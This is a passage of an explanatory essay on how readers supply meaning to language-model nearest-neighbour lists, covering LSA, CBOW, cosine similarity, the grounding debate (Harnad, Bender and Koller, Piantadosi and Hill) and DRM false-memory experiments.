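# How readers supply the meaning in lists and descriptions produced by language models

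## What a nearest-neighbour list is and what it leaves out

A language model stores each word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding. Words that people use in similar ways end up with similar vectors, so a computer can compare one word's vector with every other vector in the vocabulary and print the closest matches, which form a nearest-neighbour list. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives this list for "frog": frogs, toad, litoria, leptodactylidae, rana, lizard, eleutherodactylus.

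A zoologist would notice that "frogs" is a plural, that *Litoria*, *Rana* and *Eleutherodactylus* are genera of frogs, that Leptodactylidae is a family of them, and that a lizard is the odd one out because it is a reptile. The zoologist supplies all of this, since the list contains only seven words in order of closeness. Someone who didn't know the Latin names would get much less out of it.

This is harder to notice with everyday words, because nearly every reader knows a lot about dogs and horses. Readers may then attribute to the model relations they worked out for themselves, though the model may sometimes represent those relations even so. Judging either possibility requires knowing what a list contains, which depends on how the vectors are made.

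### How text becomes vectors

The idea behind word vectors dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor", for example, both appear near "eye" and "examined". The simplest way to use this idea is to count how often words appear near each other. Jurafsky and Martin give counts from Wikipedia text, where "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "information" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 3,325 times. Each word's row of counts is a vector, and a person can read it because each number belongs to a known context word. But the row needs a column for every word in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands, and most of the entries are zero.

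Latent semantic analysis, or LSA, compresses the table. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, applied it to 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students. They took one text sample from each of 30,473 articles and built a table with a column for each sample and a row for each of 60,768 words. Each cell held the number of times the word appeared in the sample. They weighted the counts so that words spread evenly over the encyclopedia mattered less, then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the dimensions along which a table varies most. They kept only about 300 of these dimensions, so each word became a list of about 300 numbers.

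Compressing the table to 300 dimensions can also bring the vectors of related words closer together. Writers may seldom mention gears and brakes together, since these are different parts of a car, but both words occur with "cars". "Semantic" and "carburetor" share no such word. Landauer and Dumais tested LSA on 80 synonym questions from an English exam for foreign applicants to American colleges, taking as the model's answer the option whose vector lay closest to that of the question word. LSA got 64.4% right, and the applicants averaged 64.5%. After a correction for guessing, LSA scored 52.5% with compression and 16% without it. But compression also leaves the 300 numbers without labels, because each is a blend of every cell in the original table.

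By 2013 researchers at Google had a method that replaced counting with prediction. The continuous bag-of-words model, or CBOW, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced, hides a word in running text and tries to guess it from the four words before and the four words after. It averages the vectors of those eight words into a single vector, c, and gives each candidate word w a probability:

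P(w | context) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w′ · c)

Here w · c is the dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Training starts from random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the probability of the word that stood in the gap. Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, use the example of Chris biting into a juicy something, where "plum" and "orange" both fit. Each time either word fills such a gap, training moves its vector towards the average of the vectors for the surrounding words. Those words are much the same for both, so the two vectors move closer together.

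Neither method uses the names of relations between words. The sentence "a plum is a fruit" may well be in the training text, but CBOW ignores word order and treats it as a bag of words that occur together.

LSA and CBOW are now mainly of historical interest, although Lake and Murphy found that psychologists were still using LSA in 2020 to check how closely related the words in their experiments were. Both methods give each word one fixed vector, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money have the same vector. The transformer networks that followed, including today's large language models, also start from a stored vector for each word or word fragment, but recompute it layer by layer to suit the sentence.

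### Ranking by cosine

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the dot product again. In the denominator, |a| is the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by length keeps frequent words, which have long vectors in tables of counts, from seeming close to everything. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Using only the Wikipedia counts for "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". To make a neighbour list, a program computes the cosine between the target word and every other word, sorts the results and keeps the top ten or so.

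Now take three invented vectors that are short enough to check by hand:

- horse: (2, 2, 1)
- pony: (2, 1, 2)
- saddle: (1, 2, 2)

Suppose the vectors for "horse", "pony" and "saddle" are (2, 2, 1), (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). Each has length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The dot product of horse and pony is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and that of horse and saddle is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Both pairs therefore have a cosine similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, and a neighbour list for "horse" would show "pony" and "saddle" as tied. The score doesn't show that a pony is a kind of horse and a saddle is a piece of equipment.

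The vectors for "pony" and "saddle" differ, though, in which number they share with "horse". Pony shares the first and saddle shares the second. If the first column counted appearances near "foal" and the second counted appearances near "leather", a reader who could see the columns could probably tell which word named an animal. Even without labels, subtracting the vector for "horse" gives different results, (0, −1, 1) for "pony" and (−1, 0, 1) for "saddle". The two words are equally far from "horse" but in different directions, and the cosine reflects only the distance. In three dimensions, all the vectors at a given angle to "horse" form a cone around it. In 300 dimensions, there are far more ways for words to have the same score but otherwise little in common.

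The model may still hold information about how the items are related, even though the list doesn't show it. The list leaves out most of what is in the vectors, and researchers have had some success in recovering particular relations from the full vectors.

Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so whatever vectors are used, it cannot by itself express a relation that runs one way. The cosine of horse with pony equals the cosine of pony with horse, even though a pony is a kind of horse and not the reverse. Landauer and Dumais saw a limit of this sort in their own model, which they thought unlikely to handle parts of grammar involving "ordered and hierarchical relations rather than unsigned similarities".

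### Why anyone reads the neighbours

The list discards much of what is in the vectors, but nobody can read the vectors directly. Jurafsky and Martin write that the dimensions of modern word vectors "don't have a clear interpretation". They need not have one, because rotating all the vectors together changes their numbers but not the cosines between them. Turning the three toy vectors a quarter-circle around the third axis, for example, gives (−2, 2, 1), (−1, 2, 2) and (−2, 1, 2). Five of the nine numbers have changed, but every cosine is still 8/9. *Dynamics of Meaning* (Jayatilleke and de Silva, 2026) explains that separately trained models end up with spaces that are arbitrarily rotated relative to one another because training starts from random numbers. The seventeenth number in the vector for "horse" may therefore be large in one model and close to zero in another, although both models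 put "horse" near the same words.

Rotating the vectors leaves a word's nearest neighbours unchanged, and the neighbours are words, which people know how to read. Lake and Murphy describe looking at similar words as a substitute for identifying the features behind each word. Ideally, researchers would use those features to learn when the model would apply the word, but the models have no readily interpretable features. Mikolov and colleagues had already remarked that, in earlier papers, researchers typically print a table of example words with their closest matches and "understand them intuitively", so the intuition comes from the person looking at the table.

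### The neighbours of "dog"

Lake and Murphy compared lists from several generations of models. They took the LSA list from a 2007 chapter by the psychologist Simon Dennis and made the others using BERT, an early transformer from Google, and a CBOW model trained on 630 billion words of web text. For BERT, they used the stored vectors, before the network adjusts them to a sentence.

| Model | Nine nearest neighbours of "dog" | Their cosines with "dog", in the same order |
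|---|---|---|
| LSA | barked, dogs, wagging, collie, leash, barking, lassie, kennel, wag | not given |
| CBOW | dogs, puppy, pup, canine, pet, doggie, beagle, dachshund, cat | 0.85, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74, 0.73, 0.73, 0.72, 0.72, 0.71 |
| BERT | dogs, cat, horse, animal, canine, pig, puppy, bulldog, hound | 0.67, 0.44, 0.42, 0.38, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0.35 |

All the words in the LSA list have to do with dogs, but few of them name anything like a dog. Four are verb forms for things dogs do. "Leash" and "kennel" name things people make for dogs. Only "collie" and "lassie" name particular kinds of dog, and "dogs" is the same word in the plural. Lake and Murphy find this list "problematic" on the basis of psychologists' distinction between similarity and association.

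Similar words, such as "dog" and "wolf" or "cup" and "mug", name things of the same kind that share features. Associated words, such as "dog" and "leash" or "cup" and "coffee", name things that go together in life or in text. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) uses the car as an example. A car is similar to a bike, since both have wheels and carry people, and it is associated with petrol, which it does not resemble. The difference matters when people confuse words. Lake and Murphy mention that one of them tends to mix up SUVs and minivans but still makes himself understood. If he had mixed up "SUV" and "wheel", his listeners would have concluded that he did not know what one of the words meant.

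Similarity and association each cover several semantic relations. Similarity covers "is a kind of" (beagle and dog), its reverse (animal and dog) and membership of a common category (cat and dog). Association covers a more varied set, so a reader who knows only that two words are associated still has to work out how they are related. Hill and colleagues looked at pairs from a large experiment in which people had written down the first related word that came to mind, and picked out those that scored low on a measure of similarity. These included refrigerator and food, lung and disease, sheriff and police, gravy and boat, and also wiggle and giggle, whose main connection is that they rhyme.

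Similarity and association also overlap, so they are hard to separate in data. Across the pairs in that experiment, Hill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between strength of association and closeness in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that arranges words by kind. Even the tests used on models mixed the two. In WordSim-353, then perhaps the most common test of how well models match human judgements of "similarity", coffee and cup had a higher rating than car and train. Hill and colleagues therefore had 500 native English speakers rate pairs of words for similarity alone. They tested models against those ratings, and every model, including LSA and early neural networks, captured association better than similarity.

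By this standard the CBOW and BERT lists are a clear improvement. Apart from "dogs" and "doggie", every entry is a word for an animal or a class of animals. But the relations within each list still vary, and the scores don't distinguish them. Just as "pony" and "saddle" tied in the invented example, four words tie at 0.37 in BERT's list. "Canine" names the wider family, "puppy" a young dog, "bulldog" a breed, and "pig" a different animal altogether.

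A reader who takes closeness to mean likeness would misread the scores for "horse". In LSA, "horse" is closer to "saddle" (cosine .91) than to its own plural, "horses" (.83). In CBOW and BERT, "horses" ranks first, but Lake and Murphy note that "saddle" is still closer to "horse" than "mule" and "donkeys" are in CBOW, and closer than "colt" and "zebra" are in BERT.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the method, because the amount of text changed too. The original LSA model learned from 4.6 million words, and this CBOW model from more than a hundred thousand times as many. Lake and Murphy point to a CBOW model trained on film subtitles whose neighbours for "elephant" were a mixture much like LSA's. The improvement may also come from the size of the window, meaning how many words on each side count as context. Jurafsky and Martin report that with two words on each side,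 the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools, and with five they were Dumbledore, Malfoy and half-blood. They take this as typical, with short windows favouring similar words and long windows favouring related ones. Hill and colleagues tested that idea against their ratings and found no evidence for it, and their test should count for more than a single striking example. Parsing the text first did help in their tests, so that the model learned from grammatical links between words instead of mere nearness.

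Jurafsky and Martin warn that the same program run twice on the same text can produce different neighbours, because training uses random numbers. They recommend averaging over many runs before drawing conclusions about particular words.

Researchers still print these lists, mainly to track how words change meaning. In *DHPLT*, Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026) use them to trace "AI" from video-game characters in web pages of the early 2010s to ChatGPT in those of 2024. Researchers also use the lists as a quick check that vectors are sensible. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) gives the neighbours of "France" as Spain, Italy, Paris, Germany and French, and offers this mix of three other countries, a capital city and an adjective as evidence of meaningful grouping. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) puts the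 label "financial" beside four models' neighbours for "bank" as it occurs in compound nouns. One model's list is insurance, mortgage, booking, government, bankruptcy, and another's is mortgage, gate, booking, wire, KGB. The paper calls such labels "qualitative interpretations", and labelling the second list "financial" takes considerable interpretation.

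## The argument that the reader supplies the relations

In one example, Lake and Murphy print the LSA neighbours of "statue" before they reveal the word. The neighbours are sculptured, sculptor, sculpture, Acropolis, colonnade, Athena, Parthenon and gymnasiums. Most readers soon gather that the missing word has to do with the art of ancient Greece. Some also know that the Parthenon is a temple to the goddess Athena on the Acropolis in Athens, and that it had statues of her.

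To make sense of the list, a reader has to relate its words to one another. A sculptor makes statues, the Parthenon housed statues, and some statues depicted Athena. Statues also stood in colonnades and in gymnasiums, where Greek athletes trained. None of these relations are in the list. Lake and Murphy call the result "the human interpretation of the word, not something the model has told us".

The puzzle is a little easier than it looks because three of the eight neighbours begin with "sculpt", which would point most people towards statues even if they had never heard of the Parthenon. The other five would suit "frieze" or "marble" about as well. But Lake and Murphy say only that readers would guess artwork found in Greek temples, and that seems right.

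They also suspect that researchers in their own field took these models, especially early ones like LSA, seriously as theories of word meaning partly because those researchers were supplying the relations missing from the lists. They ran no experiment to test this.

### Where the argument needs more evidence

Lake and Murphy make the case in a single paragraph. Written out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

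1. A neighbour list doesn't say how its words are related to the target word.
2. Readers can supply those relations from their own knowledge.
3. The model lacks the knowledge to supply them.
4. So the list looks more meaningful than the representation behind it really is.

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, though both are easy to accept. Step 1 holds for any list sorted by cosine, and anyone who got from "Parthenon" to "statue" has shown that readers can supply a relation. But suppose someone asks a historian of Greek art for eight words closely connected with "statue", without explanations. The historian might write exactly the words that LSA produced. That list wouldn't name any relations either, and readers would supply them in the same way, but the historian would know all of them and much more.

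The list alone can show that a reader's interpretation goes beyond what the list states, but not whether the model also represents the relations the reader supplies.

Part of Lake and Murphy's evidence that the reader supplies the relations is how the models learn. They contrast LSA and CBOW with an older neural network, for which Rogers and McClelland entered the relations by hand. Rogers and McClelland told the network that a canary is coloured yellow, not merely that "canary" and "yellow" go together. LSA and CBOW learn without labelled relations. Lake and Murphy think this matters because unlabelled links don't support inferences. Someone who knew only that "dolphin" was linked to "mammal" and to "swims" couldn't tell which was a category and which was an activity.

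Training without labels can still produce vectors that reflect relations. Lake and Murphy mention that adding the vectors for "Vietnam" and "capital" gives a vector closest to the one for "Hanoi". They attribute such results to co-occurrence, since "Paris", "capital" and "France" probably appear together more often than "Lyon", "capital" and "France" do. They add that the model doesn't know what a country or a capital is. Co-occurrence may well explain where the information came from. But if the sum is closer to "Hanoi" than to other Vietnamese cities, the vectors contain part of what a reader would otherwise have to supply.

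Other researchers have looked for relations more deliberately. Lake and Murphy describe a program by Lu, Wu and Holyoak that started from ready-made word vectors, identified the relation between "weaver" and "cloth", and recognised it in "baker" and "bread". The program did worse on opposites, and Lake and Murphy leave open whether the program or the vectors caused this. In a footnote, they grant that a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into types, can often detect from two words' vectors that one word names a kind or part of what the other names.

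They answer that if researchers need a classifier, the vectors alone, as psychologists typically use them, are insufficient. This is a fair complaint about cosine similarity but a weaker one about the vectors, because a classifier couldn't sort new pairs correctly if the vectors contained no relevant information. Guenther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019) had already traced some common misconceptions about vector models to a failure to distinguish the theory from its implementation, and ranking by cosine is an implementation choice.

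Classifiers do depend on people, who usually label the examples. In *Transformer Networks of Human Conceptual Knowledge*, Bhatia and Richie fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on features that participants had listed for various concepts. The network could then predict what people know about concepts and features that were not in those lists. Participants had supplied the relations for the training concepts, but the network had to generalise to the new ones, presumably with help from what it had already learned from text.

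Lake and Murphy also asked BERT and GPT-2 questions about animals and got inconsistent answers. This is better evidence for step 3 than a neighbour list could be, but only for those two models.

### What the program selects and what the reader adds

Even if step 3 is true, the reader still depends on the program to select the words. A poor selection would leave the reader with nothing useful to relate.

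Suppose the missing word could be any of 60,000, all equally likely. Eight words drawn at random have no connection with it, so they rule nothing out. A reader might still find a theme in them, but the reader would have invented it, and it wouldn't help identify the missing word. Now suppose the real list narrows the candidates to about 30. That helps as much as the answers to eleven well-chosen yes-or-no questions, since log₂(60,000 / 30) is about 11. But the list helps only a reader who can use it, so someone who knew no English would still have 60,000 candidates.

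The people who wrote the training text also contributed. "Parthenon" comes out near "statue" because people who knew about Greek temples wrote about them. Those writers knew how the two were connected and probably often said so in a sentence, but LSA discarded the sentences and kept only the word counts. A reader who knows the same facts can put back much of what the writers had in mind, which may be why the interpretation seems to come from the list itself. The interpretation is often correct about Greek temples, but it can still be wrong about the model.

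Lake and Murphy suggest that a person and a model working together may interpret an unknown word better than the model could alone. Comparing the model's vector for "statue" with other vectors yields only more numbers and words, but the reader can connect those words to marble figures in a museum.

A reader with the list can also do better than a reader alone. Someone who has never seen the word "eleutherodactylus" can correctly guess from its place among the neighbours of "frog" that it is some sort of frog. But "lizard" is on the same list, and a reader who had never heard of lizards would wrongly guess that they are frogs too.

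### The dictionary and the octopus

The worry that people lend their own meanings to a machine's symbols is older than LSA. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised it about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He used a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese. Searle imagined following such a program by hand and producing written answers that a Chinese speaker would take for another speaker's. He would do everything the computer does without understanding a word. Harnad concluded that the symbols have meaning as a book does, because readers give it to them, and that their interpretation is therefore "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

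Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Learning Chinese as a second language from only this dictionary would be very hard, because every definition leads to more unknown symbols. Codebreakers and scholars of lost languages have done something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way. A neighbour list resembles an entry in this dictionary with the grammar removed, and a reader who solves the "statue" puzzle is in the same position as the codebreakers.

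Harnad's solution was to connect basic symbols to the senses. A system would learn which visual features reliably distinguish horses and attach the word "horse" to them. It could then build further meanings from statements of the form "An X is a Y that is Z". Unlike a neighbour list, these statements name a relation. Harnad wasn't arguing against neural networks in general, since he thought they were a natural candidate for learning the sensory part.

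Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the same reasoning to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i it can evoke. A communicative intent is the purpose for which someone uses an expression, and understanding the expression means getting from e to i. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains expressions but not intents.

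Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies from their statistical patterns. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Its replies work well for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A talked about similar things. A may well be satisfied, but only because "A does all the work in attributing meaning to O's response". When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, O can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

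Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot would give more sensible advice, so the bear example has not held up well as a prediction of what models would fail to do. The catapult example has held up better because it shows how one side of a conversation can do all of the interpreting without noticing, even if the octopus converses well.

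Listeners also supply much of the meaning when people talk to each other. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat. In Bender and Koller's view, this differs from reading a language model's output because the photographer meant something for the listener to recover.

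Bender, Gebru and colleagues extended the point to whole paragraphs in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Lake and Murphy cite when they say that readers fill the gaps in neighbour lists. Bender, Gebru and colleagues write that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". People make sense of a text by forming a picture of the writer and of what the writer assumes they know. They do this even when the writer is a stranger or the text comes from a machine. According to the paper, machine text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. The paper argues that it could have none of these because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

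That last argument infers what a model lacks from how it was trained, and newer evidence goes against part of it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined six models from four families for signs of what a user wanted but had not said, and reports that this unstated intent could be read from the internal states of all six. In three of them, however, the default reply didn't act on it. For example, someone who shared a first finished creative project would get suggestions for improving it. In these cases the model contained more than its output showed, the reverse of what Lake and Murphy suspect about neighbour lists. This doesn't show that the models have intents of their own, only that they can detect a user's.

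### Patterns of use and speakers' intentions

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, agree that models don't understand, but deny that text is mere form. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that much of a word's meaning lies in how people use it. Written text records part of that use, so a model that captures the patterns in text captures part of the meaning, in a limited and distorted way. This explains how a model can recombine form into new text that is relevant and makes sense. That ability is puzzling if, as Bender and Koller hold, the model has access only to form.

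Durt and colleagues give the reader a large role too. They asked GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, and it produced an answer about feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. Readers can easily identify with the answer, although nobody had the experience it describes. Writing always leaves out most of the situation it refers to, and readers are used to filling in the rest, which makes it easier for a machine to be convincing.

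They recommend distinguishing between understanding a text and understanding it as an author's utterance. This distinction fits the "statue" list. A reader who thinks of Greek temples has understood the words. If the reader makes a mistake, it is in supposing that whatever produced the list was thinking of Greek temples too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a definite meaning on a given occasion only if a speaker's intentions fix it, and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions. Imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention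 determines what she said, even though all her listeners understood something else.

In the "statue" list, "gymnasiums" could mean Greek training grounds or school sports halls. Readers choose the Greek meaning because "Parthenon" comes just before it. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the choice is the reader's alone, since nobody intended either meaning. The choice may still be sensible, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from outputs that, strictly speaking, mean nothing.

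One reply is that models get their reference second-hand. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models trained on that community's text may inherit reference in much the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the case of Sita, who overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which sort of bat it was. Her words mean whatever the first speaker intended. But they think people rarely use ambiguous words like that, and that a speaker who says "bat" normally has one kind in mind.

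### Meaning as conceptual role

All these arguments depend on the premise that meaning needs something besides words, such as objects, experience or intentions. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that it always does in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They think a concept's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts.

They begin with words that have no obvious object to refer to, such as "justice", or "perpetual motion machine", which can't refer to anything because no such machine is possible. People also easily understand "aphid-sized accordion" without needing one to exist. They then argue that even ordinary objects explain less of a word's meaning than one would think. A postage stamp is usually a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of glass, make them larger than a house, or replace them with online payment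 records. Nobody who learns the word has considered all these possibilities, yet people recognise them as stamps because they share a role, which is that someone pays for the stamp and attaches it to a letter to have it delivered. If the idea of payment changes, as it did with credit cards, the idea of a stamp changes with it.

If this is right, the relations between internal states could be the meanings, or a large part of them, and a model could have them without having seen a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill cite several results suggesting that models acquire such relations from text. Researchers have found a line in the space of word vectors that runs from "small" to "big", and another from "safe" to "dangerous", and words fall along each line in roughly the order people would put them. A model trained on text alone recovered important parts of how colours are arranged by similarity. Other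 researchers have matched the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without starting from a list of matching words.

They also explain why text could be enough for a language model to reconstruct human concepts. People's concepts shape what they write, so text carries traces of those concepts, much as the moon's movements carry enough traces of gravity to build a theory of it. Mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one, and text may be a similarly partial record of human thought. The comparison doesn't prove that any language model has done this reconstruction, but it undermines the claim that none could.

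The argument from Piantadosi and Hill that matters most for step 3 is that nobody can tell what meanings a model has from its training data or design, because neither shows how its internal states relate to one another. One has to examine the states. Training on text is therefore not enough to establish Lake and Murphy's conclusion that a model lacks the relations, and a list that makes sense is not enough to establish that the model understands it.

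Piantadosi and Hill reply to Lake and Murphy, though not about neighbour lists. They agree that models lack much of what Lake and Murphy say they lack, including reference, better inference and more consistent abstract reasoning, but disagree about what these gaps show. They point out that before anyone knew water was H₂O, people's concept of water was poorer than it is now but not meaningless. They would say the same of a model, or an octopus, that has never seen what it talks about.

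The two sides differ less on relations than they may seem to, since both hold that the type of relation matters. Lake and Murphy write that knowing what a dog is takes more than connecting "dog" with "toy", "fur" and "mammal". One must also know that dogs play with toys, that fur covers their bodies and that they belong to the category of mammals. In Piantadosi and Hill's example, a stamp is *attached to* a letter *so that* someone will deliver it. A list of neighbours for "stamp" such as "letter, payment, delivery" would leave out these relations.

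This also limits what some of Piantadosi and Hill's evidence can show. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that they rely on the match between the geometry of networks and human judgements of similarity, whereas conceptual-role theories have traditionally also required a system to be sensitive to which thoughts follow from which and how they combine. Vectors could match people's similarity ratings perfectly and still put an animal and a piece of equipment at the same distance from "horse", as the invented vectors for "pony" and "saddle" do. The lines from "small" to "big" are stronger evidence, because they pick out a particular way in which words differ.

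Some philosophers doubt that relations between concepts could be enough for meaning. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories that explain meaning by inference need some interaction with the world to get started. By contrast, *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024) proposes treating a word's stored vector as its prototypical meaning, in the sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If so, the vector for "statue" would contain a good deal of information about statues, and the eight neighbours would be a crude way to read it.

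The dispute is partly about what counts as meaning, and Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) say in *Distributional Semantics* that satisfactory accounts of meaning are hard to find. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that about half of the researchers in the field who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Charity towards people and machines

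People also credit one another with knowledge they may not have. A listener assumes that a speaker's words make sense and reflect some understanding unless there is reason to think otherwise, which philosophers call interpretive charity. Lake and Murphy admit that this assumption is sometimes wrong, because some people can carry on a reasonable conversation about a subject and later turn out to know almost nothing about it.

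The main reason to be charitable to people but not to models is that with people it usually works. As Durt and colleagues point out, until recently a complex text nearly always had a human author, so readers who assumed one were nearly always right. Lake and Murphy add that people also show what they know by using language to get things done in the world. A person who says "knife" can usually find one, pass it to someone else and ask for a blunter one to cut the butter.

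They would extend charity to a machine on similar terms. They say that a system with perception and motor control that could follow instructions and describe what it saw would have earned the assumption that its words reflect knowledge. This is a test of behaviour that machines can pass by degrees, and current models that can describe a photograph or carry out instructions on a computer partly pass it. Piantadosi and Hill would presumably find the test too strict, since they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and people understand many things, such as justice, that no one can pick up or point to.

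Charity of this kind would apply to text that a system generates, whereas a program makes a neighbour list by comparing stored vectors, without running the rest of the network. Even a model that had passed every test Lake and Murphy could think of would yield a list of words without the relations between them. But if someone asks a current chatbot how the Parthenon is connected with statues, it will answer that the temple once housed a huge statue of Athena. That sentence gives the relation, so the reader doesn't have to supply it. The reader still has to judge whether the sentence reflects any knowledge of temples and statues, and the neighbours of "statue" don't help with that.

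## Experiments on how people connect words and random answers

The "statue" puzzle suggests that readers supply relations, but Lake and Murphy didn't measure how often readers do this or how far they will go. Psychologists, and at least one sociologist, have been studying both questions since the 1950s, mostly without language models. They chose the material themselves, so they could tell what participants had added to it.

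### Recalling a word that was not on the list

The psychologist James Deese read 36 lists of 12 words to 50 students, who wrote down as many words as they could after each list. To build each list, he chose a word and collected the words people most often say first when they hear it. The list for "sleep" included bed, rest, awake, tired and dream but not "sleep", yet 44% of the students wrote down "sleep". Nobody wrote down "butterfly" after hearing the list for that word.

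Deese explained the difference in *On the Prediction of Occurrence of Particular Verbal Intrusions in Immediate Recall* (1959). "Bed" and "tired" often make people think of sleep, but "yellow" and "net", from the other list, seldom make people think of butterflies. Across the lists, the strength of the associations from the listed words to the unlisted word had a correlation of 0.87 with false recall of that word.

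Roediger and McDermott revived the method in *Creating False Memories* (1995). In their first experiment, 36 students heard six of the lists and falsely recalled the absent word 40% of the time. In the second, 30 students heard lists of 15 words and falsely recalled the absent word 55% of the time, while recalling 47% of the words from the middle of the lists. Later the students were shown a set of words and marked the ones they had heard. For lists they had already tried to recall, they said they remembered hearing the absent word about as often as they did for words that were on the lists.

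Psychologists call the procedure the DRM task, after Deese, Roediger and McDermott, and its result is among the most reliable in the study of memory. Petilli, Marelli and colleagues (2024), in *From vector spaces to DRM lists*, counted about 500 publications on it. According to the review *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, people make the error even when told to avoid it. How often they make it depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists, all designed to produce the error. For some lists, 60% or more of the participants falsely remembered the absent word, but for the list built around "king", only about one in ten did.

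The DRM task resembles the "statue" puzzle in that a reader gets a set of related words and comes up with the one they have in common. It differs in two important ways. Researchers built the connection into the lists by using human word associations, and a participant who writes "sleep" misremembers what was on the list but correctly identifies what the words have in common.

The task also shows people supplying a missing word, but not necessarily a relation between words. Someone can write "sleep" without thinking that a bed is for sleeping in or that dreams happen during sleep. One common explanation is that "bed" and "tired" bring "sleep" to mind, and people later mistake having thought of the word for having heard it. Another is that people store the gist of the list and forget the details. Neither explanation requires labelled relations. The first requires only links of different strengths,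 which Lake and Murphy found inadequate in LSA.

### Predicting false memories from word vectors

Deese's predictor, now called backward associative strength, is the proportion of people who respond to a word on the list with the absent word, averaged across the list. It works well, but Petilli and colleagues cite the worry that using people's associations to predict people's associations is circular. They add the practical problem that association norms exist for only a few languages.

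Word vectors offer a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's explicit judgements. To use them, researchers average the vectors v₁ to vₙ of the n studied words to get a central point, or centroid, and then take the cosine between the centroid and the vector for a new word, w:

similarity = cos(w, (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n)

Petilli and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, people were more likely to falsely recognise a new word when this score was higher. Most theories of memory don't make predictions this specific. *An embedded computational framework of memory* points out that memory models can often predict how many errors people will make but not which words they will wrongly recall.

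Petilli and colleagues then used a program to make the lists. It groups words with similar vectors into clusters, selects words near the middle of a cluster for people to study, and leaves out the word closest to the centroid of those words. It also picks words from farther away for comparison. In two experiments, the lists reproduced the usual effects of meaning on false memory. Gatti, Petilli and colleagues (2025) report in *False memories from nowhere* that people falsely recognise even made-up words.

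Among the experiments on false memory, those using the program's lists come closest to showing people a nearest-neighbour list. A program chose words by the similarity of their vectors, and people then claimed to have seen the word at the centre, which was not on the list. The vectors predicted which word people would supply, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers make up everything that connects such a list. As in the original task, though, participants did not have to say how the words were connected.

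### Judging whether three words belong together

Measuring the connections that readers make up requires words with no planted connection. In *Intuition in the Context of Discovery* (1990), Bowers, Regehr and colleagues showed people two sets of three words at a time, such as "playing, credit, report" and "still, pages, music". The words in the first set can all be paired with a hidden word, "card", while the second set is a random mixture. People who couldn't find the hidden word still picked the set that had one somewhat more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

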